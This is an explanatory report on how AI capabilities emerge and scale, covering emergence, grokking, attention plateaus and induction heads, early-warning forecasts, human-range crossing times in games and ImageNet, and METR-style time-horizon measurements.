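A model's average loss falls smoothly during training, but its score on a particular task can stay at the level of guessing for a long time and then rise quickly. This can happen if the average combines many separate gains, as in the quantization model.

### Emergence and grokking

Emergence is a capability's rise from near baseline to clearly useful over a short span of scale or training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. To study emergence within one training run, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different steps.

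When a skill appears suddenly during training, it can also appear suddenly as model size increases. Suppose a small model would learn a skill at step 200,000 and a large one at step 100,000, but developers stop training both at step 143,000. Only the large model ends up with the skill, so a graph of score against size shows a jump, even though the small model would have learned the skill with more training.

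In grokking, a network improves suddenly on unseen problems long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small sets of algorithmic problems and found that performance on unseen problems could rise from chance to perfect in this way. Smaller data sets required more training before this happened. The training loss is already low when the improvement comes, whereas in emergence within a run, the training loss on the skill usually falls at the same time. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that language models usually underfit their training text as a whole, although they may already have fitted a narrow pattern such as addition.

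### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A task that counts as solved only if all ten of its steps are right works like the ten-token answer in the previous section. If errors are independent, the success rates are:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
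|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on each step less than doubles between the first two rows, but the success rate rises about 350-fold. A small test makes the change look even more sudden. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with 50% accuracy per step has a 91% chance of solving none of them and so appearing to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for exact answers, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model sizes. When they counted how many tokens were wrong in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. A larger test set showed that even the small models got exact answers more often than chance.

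They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, which check whether the answer matches exactly or whether the model gives the right option the highest probability. That share depends partly on how many of the tasks use those metrics, so the arithmetic experiments are better evidence.

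If this argument is right, a forecaster who measures accuracy on each step can anticipate the jump. The jump still matters, because someone who needs all ten steps to be right gets a useful tool only after it happens.

### Jumps that remain with smoother scoring

Some jumps persist under continuous measures. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of 12 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, scores improved from the start as loss on the training text fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K. On these, models of every size stayed at baseline until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily.

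For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that a model gave to the correct option. That probability also began to rise only at the threshold. The Brier score, a continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, improved earlier. For one question, it is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and a model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models did no better than 0.75 before the threshold. A model that is confidently wrong can improve its score towards 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning any answers.

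This is compatible with Bhagia and colleagues' finding that loss on correct MMLU answers falls steadily, because that loss does not measure how probable the wrong answers are.

If a capability appears at a certain loss, the model size at which it appears depends on the amount of training data. Under the corrected Hoffmann formula, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes about 3.6 billion parameters with 200 billion training tokens, but only 1.4 billion with 2 trillion tokens. These sizes are only illustrative, because losses on different collections of text are not comparable. It is also unclear why such different tests share a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest only that the four tests are harder than the other eight.

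A flat average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, used 56 models to study six multiple-choice tasks on which performance appears to jump suddenly. They sorted the questions by how well the weaker models had answered them. As training compute increased, performance on the hard questions first got worse and then improved, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, so the average stayed nearly flat, then rose quickly once both groups were improving.

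One of the hard questions asks where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP assigned an average of 29% probability to an answer that would be right without the word "doesn't", and 18% to the correct answer. A model that has learned the fact about heat but overlooks the negation will do worse on this question than one that guesses at random.

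The trend on easy questions is harder to interpret. One easy question asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The weaker models gave 44% to the correct option, which was listed first, and less to each option after it. They may have favoured the first option because of its position. If so, part of the later decline on easy questions could come from models losing a bias that happened to help them.

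Wu and Lo also used the two trends to make forecasts. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the extrapolations. The result captured the later rise on three tasks. However, they had set the threshold by looking at where accuracy rose, which a real forecaster could not do.

### Different outcomes from the same training recipe

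Most scaling studies train one model of each size, so chance can affect where a jump appears. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting parameters and, usually, the random order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share that did well rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A study with one run per size could therefore show a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

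The task also required a minimum model size. Models with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, but most runs did not succeed until the models were larger. Runs still split into good and bad when the researchers measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

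Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues randomized only the last attention layer and the output layer of existing Qwen2.5 models and continued their training, using 80 random seeds for each data mix. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most models with 500 million parameters scored near 0%. At 10%, some still scored near 0%, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored at about that level or higher. Models with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached it when MMLU questions made up 10% of the data.

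Model size and data composition therefore affected the chance of success. But many of the successful models scored little better than guessing, so they had mainly learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Retraining two layers from scratch may also produce different variation from training a whole model.

### Why learning starts slowly

Many sudden gains seem to depend on attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different tokens. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head mixes their information in those proportions. Early in training, the weights are nearly equal, so if the right answer depends on one token out of 512, that token makes up only about 0.2% of the mixture.

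*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem in a simple model. The input is a sequence of T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the correct output is a fixed transformation of the last token. The model has to learn which token to attend to and how to transform it.

The model must learn which token to attend to and what transformation to apply, and each is hard to learn without the other. While attention is spread evenly, the model gets only a weak signal about the transformation. Until it has learned something about the transformation, attending to the right token hardly lowers the loss, so attention barely changes. The transformation improves slightly first, which makes attending to the right token more useful. As attention to that token increases, the signal about the transformation gets stronger. The loss hardly moves at first,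 then falls sharply once this feedback becomes strong enough.

From the equations for the two parts, Zucchet and colleagues derived the length of the initial plateau:

plateau = ½·T√d · ln(ε·T√d)

Here ε is the fraction by which the loss must fall for the plateau to count as over. The logarithm changes slowly, so the plateau's length is roughly proportional to the context length, T.

### Context length and repetition

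If the relevant token appears B times in the context, it gets B times as much attention at the start. In simulations of the simple model, the plateau followed

plateau = 1.51 · T^0.99 · B^(−0.99) · d^0.49

Doubling the context length doubles the plateau, and showing the relevant token twice halves it. For a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, a standard optimization method, on a slightly more realistic version of the task, the fit was

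plateau = 0.76 · T^0.80 · B^(−0.80) · d^1.29

Doubling the context length makes the plateau about 74% longer. The exponents depended on the model design and the optimizer. Replacing Adam with a simpler optimizer made learning much slower.

Repetition between training examples can help too. Suppose the same token appears in the relevant position in a fraction p of the examples. The model soon learns how to transform that token, which makes it useful to attend to the position, and this speeds up learning about all the other tokens. In the simple model, the plateau is proportional to

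T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, using one token in 20% of the examples shortens the plateau by about 44% but slows learning in the long run.

Zucchet and colleagues then tested a task closer to what language models do. The context contains pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and the model has to supply its partner. Transformers typically solve this with an induction head, which relies on two attention steps. The first step records which token came before each token. The second finds where the current token appeared earlier and copies the token that followed it. The time until accuracy reached 5% was

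plateau = 0.55 · (vocabulary size)^0.79 · (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplies the time by 4.8. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent is high because the model has to learn two attention patterns together. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar relation for a minimal two-layer model, where the time grows with the square of the context length.

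On this task, repetition within the context made learning up to about 4 times as fast, and repetition between examples up to about twice as fast. Too much repetition led models to learn shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent partner in the context, which fail when nothing repeats. In the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, when there were too few tasks, training on more examples led models to memorise the tasks. Repetition can therefore make a skill appear sooner but work in fewer situations.

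### When skills appear in language models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same process in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The study used checkpoints from ten seeds at each of five model sizes, mostly 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000. In one task, the prompt gives a sequence of numbers and then repeats it without the last number, which the model has to supply.

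All ten models learned to do this at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at different training steps depending on the seed, though larger models learned it sooner on average. The pattern was similar on three other tasks, such as continuing a numbered list. In the runs examined closely, the probability of the correct token also jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so the sudden change did not come from counting only the top answer.

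Baherwani and colleagues tested whether attention was holding the models back, using the first successful checkpoint and the one before it. They gave both the same prompt and copied the attention weights of selected heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, without changing any parameters. Copying the weights of up to 16 heads was enough for the earlier checkpoint to show the skill, so the rest of its network could already use the relevant information once attention supplied it.

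This shows only that attention was the last obstacle. The researchers chose the attention heads that had the largest effect on that prompt, and the two checkpoints were usually just 1,000 steps apart, so the skill might not have been available much earlier. Different prompts for the same skill also began to work at different steps, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the result for any one of them.

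Artificial tasks gave stronger evidence, because the researchers knew which tokens mattered. In one task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) also found that directly changing attention altered the length of the plateau, and that attention improved during the plateau, before performance did.

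In another task, the model had to determine whether a hidden subset of cells contained an even or odd number of ones. Subsets of about half the cells were the hardest to learn, so tasks do not always get harder as fewer tokens matter. This may be because there are more possible subsets of that size, with 12,870 ways to choose 8 cells out of 16 but only 16 ways to choose one.

Models with more attention heads did better on both artificial tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the right pattern separately, so adding heads raises the chance that one finds it. This could explain why larger models acquire skills sooner. It is unknown whether the same mechanism accounts for sudden gains in complex abilities. Zucchet and colleagues note that simple networks without attention can also learn abruptly, and that reports of emergence in large models often do not separate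 the effects of size and training time.

### What sets the number of training steps

Experiments on real text complicate the effect of context length. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the length of the training passages and the batch size, which is the number of passages used in each step. Induction heads began to form after about

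steps = 574,000 / (batch size^0.37 · context length^0.62)

At 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per step, this gives about 2,800 steps. The table compares the effects of doubling different quantities, calculated from the fitted exponents.

| Quantity doubled | Setting | Steps before the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | Finding one relevant token, transformer | × 1.7 |
| Appearances of the relevant token | Finding one relevant token, transformer | × 0.57 |
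| Number of pairs | Recalling a partner | × 4.8 |
| Vocabulary size | Recalling a partner | × 1.7 |
| Context length | Induction heads, real text | × 0.65 |
| Batch size | Induction heads, real text | × 0.77 |

A longer context delays learning in the artificial tasks, but on real text it reduces the number of training steps needed. Aoyama and colleagues explain that longer passages make the relevant token harder to find, but also supply more tokens per step and more repeated word pairs, which seem to matter more. Doubling the passage length cuts the number of steps by 35%, but learning still takes about 30% more tokens in total.

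The effect of repetition is also weaker on real text. When more of the passages contained repeated word pairs, induction heads became stronger and developed faster once they started forming, but they did not clearly start sooner. In text generated from real word-pair statistics, repetition could determine whether they formed at all. If a repeated word was followed by the same word as before only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often words repeated.

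Aoyama and colleagues found that model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, had no significant effect on when induction heads formed. This is hard to reconcile with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models acquire skills sooner. The first study measured attention patterns and the second timed correct answers, so larger models may need less training after the pattern forms to use it to answer correctly. Size may also matter more for skills that appear later in training.

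These results do not give a single timescale for all capabilities. When a skill depends on finding a few relevant tokens, the number of training steps needed to learn it depends on how hard those tokens are to find and how much useful signal each step provides. The random seed also affects when the skill appears. None of the formulas has been shown to work for a complex ability such as writing a correct proof.

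### What early signs can predict

Sudden gains make safety testing harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, warns that if a dangerous capability can appear after a little more training, testing earlier checkpoints gives limited assurance about the final model.

Fine-tuning can help predict the scale at which a capability will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on a task rise above chance at a smaller scale than models without this training. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the capability. Their tests included MMLU and GSM8K.

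Within a training run, part of the mechanism behind a skill may appear before the skill does. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seeds. The skill that depends on induction heads appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The attention head for the first part of this mechanism, which finds the previous token, appeared a median of 975 steps earlier. Models that developed this head earlier also tended to acquire the skill earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The best rule based on training loss had the same correlation but gave only 50 steps' warning.

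The warning time changed with the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. A proportional rule worked better, with the skill appearing at about 1.19 times the step of the early sign. If the sign appears at step 10,000, the forecast is step 11,900, with a range from 11,100 to 13,600. Howe set this range before testing it on five runs with a new learning rate, and all five fell within it.

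The early sign can also be a false alarm. Howe created an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not acquire the full skill. The sign appeared in all ten. Counting the sign only if the model's copying also partly improved at the same time eliminated the false alarms.

This method needs a known early sign, and researchers have not identified one for most capabilities of concern. Howe tested one simple skill in small models. No one has yet explained the ratio of 1.19, and it may differ for other skills. A frontier developer usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no set of similar runs from which to estimate the warning time or the rate of false alarms.

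## How far it is from baseline to superhuman

The year in which AI will outperform people at a skill depends on the crossing time, which is the distance from baseline to superhuman divided by the speed of progress. A forecaster can't work out that year from the number of training steps the skill takes. In chess, a beginner has an Elo rating of about 800, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. Programs that gain 42 points a year need about 50 years to cover the 2,082 points in between. A short crossing time can therefore mean that progress was fast or that the two levels were close together.

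### Past crossings

The table shows how long machines took to cross all or part of the human range on seven tasks.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
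| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Limit Texas hold 'em poker | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The chess dates come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. The paper does not use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. The start date is less certain because it rests on a chart that gives no source, and another chart puts a machine above 1,000 points in about 1950. Programs kept improving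 after passing the best players, gaining about 43 points a year up to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives only a minimum, 33 years, because it is unclear how well the early programs played. The end date is also debatable, because the program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, who fell ill and withdrew after six drawn games.

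The end date for Go is more certain. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half. The start date is much less certain, because early Go programs did not play in rated tournaments.

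DeepMind's AlphaStar may not have passed the top of the human range in StarCraft. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, counts the crossing as complete when AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have ranked 13th that year, but that win does not show that AlphaStar was superhuman. Many observers also objected that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right, though the comparison is harder than it looks.

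AI passed from baseline to superhuman quickly on ImageNet, and the distance was short. In the annual ImageNet contest, a program named five categories for each photograph and was marked right if one of them was correct. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the lower human level at a 19% error rate, the median of five people who tried the task. It set the upper level at 5.1%, the error rate of one person who had studied many of the 1,000 categories. The best program's error rate was 15.3% in 2012 and, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, 3.6% by December 2015. Few people practise this task, so nobody knows how well a talented and dedicated person could do.

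Models did well on standard image collections and passed people on ImageNet, but AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people still outperformed them at recognizing objects in real applications.

Even a short distance can take a long time to cross. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (2018) reports that automated systems started just below expert level and still took around ten years to reach it.

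These histories are a small and biased sample. Five of the seven tasks are games, and the list leaves out tasks on which machines have not yet reached a high human level, which will include some of the slowest crossings. The game-playing programs were also specialised. General models may cross at a different speed, and several crossings in 2026 were much faster.

### How the end points change the answer

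The choice of baseline can more than halve the time measured from baseline to superhuman. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a yearly rating list that begins in 1984, when the leading program was rated 1631, slightly above the average player's 1500. By 2005, a program on an ordinary computer had passed the best people. Programs therefore took 21 years to become superhuman from roughly the level of an average player, compared with 49 years from that of a beginner.

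The length of a crossing also depends on where it is taken to end. If the chess crossing ends with Deep Blue's victory in 1997, it took 40 years. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) similarly reports "about four decades" for chess, and about two decades for backgammon.

AI Impacts calls the human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet "trained human" level, but *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which is also the source of the poker dates, calls it average. The latter counts a program as superhuman only when its error rate is half as high, which happened in 2017. It also reports that around 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so small differences between a person and a program mean little.

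### How wide the human range is

Some people expect AI to pass through the human range quickly because they think the range is narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between either of them and a chimpanzee. All human brains have nearly the same design, so it might take little engineering to get from one end of the range to the other.

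AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that the range is wide, at least in performance. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study found that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Both comparisons exclude most of the population, since they include only people who had chosen the field.

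Neither argument shows how much work it takes to improve an AI system. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but it doesn't follow that adding a random part would make it better. In the same way, harmful mutations could produce large differences between people even if improving on the human brain were very hard. Past cases of AI going from baseline to superhuman are more direct evidence, and most of them took decades.

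*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?* argues that on many tasks the median practitioner is much closer in skill to a beginner than to the best. In chess, the average player is 700 rating points above a beginner and 1,382 below the record rating. If this is typical, AI could already be useful for most of the time it takes to go from baseline to superhuman.

Grace gives a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Each doubling of hardware added only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program, so crossing the range through hardware alone would have taken 35 to 69 doublings. From the correlation between brain size and intelligence, Grace roughly estimates that doubling a human brain would add 300 points, in which case seven doublings would be enough. Grace acknowledges that the estimate combines several doubtful correlations, so it shows only that a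 different kind of system could need far fewer hardware doublings.

### People and models on the same scales

A model can be far better than people at one skill and worse at another, so measuring both on a single scale is misleading. Most people score very well on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on doctoral-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

One index from 2026 handles this by estimating four skills for each model and for nine levels of human ability, from the average person to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a weight for how much each skill counts towards the score. As the weighted sum of skills increases, the expected score rises along an S-curve, starting from the score expected from guessing. The table shows where the best models stood on 1 September 2026, with forecasts that extend the recent trend.

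| Skill | Best models | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Above the average person, below experts | Level with an expert by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human level | Already crossed |
| Long tasks as an agent | About level with a skilled generalist | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, since nobody had tested recent models on them | None |

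If the forecast for agents is right, that part of the passage from baseline to superhuman will take less than a year. But the evidence is thin, because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the human levels for long tasks come from only a few measurements. Four of the researchers' ten fits of the index placed people differently, with models about to pass every human level on long tasks but still below the average person on puzzles. Stronger models have also come out since September.

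The result for science is also weaker evidence than it seems. Experts scored 43% on one set of chemistry questions, and the best model scored 81%. Broad recall across a whole field helps with such questions, but it is different from being able to do research.

### Measuring difficulty by human time

Another way to measure distance is by how long a task takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and tested models on the same tasks. They defined a model's time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

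In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other kinds of task. The chance of success is

success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and c is the score from guessing, which is zero for most open-ended tasks. The difficulty slope, β, is how much the log-odds of success fall when t doubles. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, so they are 0 at 50% success, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%.

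The average slope on METR's software tasks was about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

### Horizons in different domains

METR used published scores on nine benchmarks, together with its own software tasks and reports on Tesla's driver-assistance system.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
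|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, code and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

The time horizon for computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter than for the other intellectual tasks, but it was growing at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings at about four months each, so METR put computer use about two years behind. Poor tools may partly explain the gap, because inaccurate mouse clicks occurred in more than 75% of the failures examined in OSWorld, one of the benchmarks. The estimated horizon could also be well off, because OSWorld published only overall scores and METR had to assume a slope of 0.6.

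The 20-month doubling time for Tesla comes from drivers' reports of how far the car went before they had to take over. METR converted distance to time and assumed a constant rate of failure. Drivers may have used the system mainly where they expected it to work. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead but lacked suitable data for it, so the Tesla figure does not represent self-driving in general.

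The method works only if the time humans take predicts difficulty, which it hardly does for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this figure means little because a question about a long video need not involve more steps than one about a short video. On GPQA Diamond, the relation between the time humans take and models' success disappeared as models approached the top score.

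Many of the human times are rough estimates. For the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, one METR researcher used roughly how long similar problems had taken him when practising for job interviews. Benchmark tasks also take few resources to run and score, which makes them easier to improve on than real work. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it studied few domains with short horizons, where slow growth might be most likely.

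The horizons are now out of date. For software tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but such estimates are uncertain because the tests include few tasks that long.

### From 10% to 90% success

The slope and the doubling time together determine how long a model family takes to go from usually failing at a task to usually succeeding. Going from 10% to 90% success requires a gain of 2 × ln 9, or 4.39, units of log-odds. Each doubling of the horizon adds β units, so that gain takes 4.39/β doublings.

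| Difficulty slope | Doublings needed | At 4 months per doubling | At 20 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 12 months | 4.9 years |

With a slope of 0.6, for example, a model completes 10% of one-hour tasks when its horizon is about 5 minutes and 90% when its horizon is about 12.7 hours. The slope of 1.5 is only an illustration. METR found that LiveCodeBench's slope was much higher than 0.6 but did not publish an average.

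A steep slope shortens the crossing because each doubling of the horizon raises the success rate more, so two domains with the same doubling time can have very different crossing times. A steep slope also makes the change look more sudden, since success stays close to zero until the horizon approaches the length of the task.

The 12-year figure should not be taken as a forecast for Tesla, because it is based on a logistic curve. If a car fails at a constant rate, as METR assumed, its chance of completing a drive of length t is 2^(−t/h), and going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 doublings, or 7.4 years at 20 months each.

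The success rate that counts as superhuman can be lower or higher than 90%, depending on the task. People completed only about 72% of OSWorld's tasks, and going from 10% to 72% takes 5.2 doublings at a slope of 0.6. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* puts the best AI systems of the time at a little over 40% on OSWorld, even though the tasks took people a median of only about 112 seconds. Work that requires 99% reliability needs another four doublings after 90%, or 16 months at the faster pace.

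The same arithmetic explains why programs went from baseline to superhuman quickly on ImageNet. The distance, from 81% to 94.9% correct, is only about 1.5 units of log-odds. The best programs improved by about 0.53 units a year between 2012 and 2015. That is much slower than METR's software trend, where models gain 1.8 units a year at a slope of 0.6 and one doubling every four months.

### A flatter slope in everyday work

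*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured the slope on a much wider range of work and found it far flatter. The study started from a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation and kept those for which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks, from management to health care, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

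A language model wrote realistic examples of each task, and the 41 models answered them in up to 700 words. People with experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Across 60,845 ratings, 60% of answers got at least a 7, and 27% got a 9.

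When a task took people ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27. That would lower a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. The log-odds fell by about 0.08 per doubling of the time people took, compared with 0.6 for METR's software tasks in Kwa and colleagues' analysis.

Part of this difference comes from how the two groups calculated the slope. METR fitted each model separately and averaged the results, while Mertens and colleagues pooled all the models, which can flatten the curve. When they pooled METR's data too, they got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase, which reduces the difference from more than sevenfold to fourfold.

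Because the slope is so flat, the doubling time is misleading, and the success rate is the better measure here. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the task length at which frontier models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimate of four months. But the log-odds of success on a given task rise by only 0.41 a year, less than a quarter of the rate for METR's software tasks. At that pace, the success rate on a task takes 10.7 years, or about 47 doublings, to rise from 10% to 90%. That many doublings would multiply the task length by more than 100 trillion.

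Models have less far to go on most of these tasks, because they already did fairly well on them. For a task of median length, the fitted success rate was about 57% in the second quarter of 2024 and takes 4.7 years to reach 90%, in about early 2029. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030 for acceptable work and 78–91% for work better than the average worker's. They regard these projections as the fast end of what is likely, because computing power may not keep growing at its recent pace.

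This kind of progress is broad and gradual, and they compare it to a rising tide. METR's steeper slope fits what they call crashing waves, in which models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on one narrow set of tasks after another.

Newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks, but models with more than 100 billion parameters had their greatest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks. The slopes were 0.32 and 0.23 per tenfold increase. Adding parameters may therefore help less on long tasks than the other improvements in newer models, though this comparison is between existing models that differ in more than size.

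### Why the two slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues rule out several simple explanations for the difference. METR's tests include tasks that take people seconds, but removing the shortest ones lowered the pooled slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. The workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would have to be off by a median factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Pooling the models doesn't explain the flatness either, because the curves for individual models were mostly about as flat as the pooled one.

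They suggest that the kind of task matters more. Many of METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, require a chain of steps in which one error ruins the result. If longer tasks have more such steps, success falls quickly with length. A report may take a person many hours to write without depending on such a chain, just as a longer video doesn't necessarily make a question about it harder.

Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, close to the average for all work. The survey's format may explain more, because each example came with all the information needed to answer it, and models did not have to open files, use software or deal with other people over several days. The survey therefore leaves out some of what makes long projects difficult.

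Errors in the ratings could flatten the slope further. If workers misjudged a fifth of the answers at random, a true success rate of 95% would appear as 77% and one of 5% as 23%, which would cut the difference in log-odds from 5.9 to 2.4. Such mistakes are less likely when the answer is a program that has to pass a test. Mertens and colleagues consider noise of this kind unlikely to bias their estimates much, but they did not measure it by having several workers rate the same answers.

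Both slopes can be right for different parts of the same job. A model could draft most of a software engineer's documents acceptably for years, while its ability to complete week-long programming projects rises from near zero within two or three years. To find out how much of the gap between the slopes is due to scoring, researchers could have experienced workers rate the models' answers to METR's tasks and compare the ratings with the automatic results.

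## What makes a capability improve faster in calendar time

How fast a capability improves in a given year depends on how strongly it responds to each input and how quickly developers increase or improve that input. The inputs include compute, data, training methods and research effort. Two capabilities can respond equally to more data and still improve at different speeds if data for one is easier to collect.

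### The arithmetic of a yearly gain

If the loss on a task follows a power law in each input, the gain over one year is

fall in ln(loss) = sum over inputs of (exponent × ln(yearly growth of the input))

Suppose compute is the only input and developers increase it fourfold every year. On a task with an exponent of 0.05, the loss falls by about 7% a year, because 4^(−0.05) is 0.93. On a task with an exponent of 0.15, it falls by about 19% a year. Halving the loss takes ten years on the first task and three years and four months on the second. The growth rate matters less than the exponent. If compute grew fivefold a year instead, the loss would fall by about 8% a year on the first task and 21% on the second.

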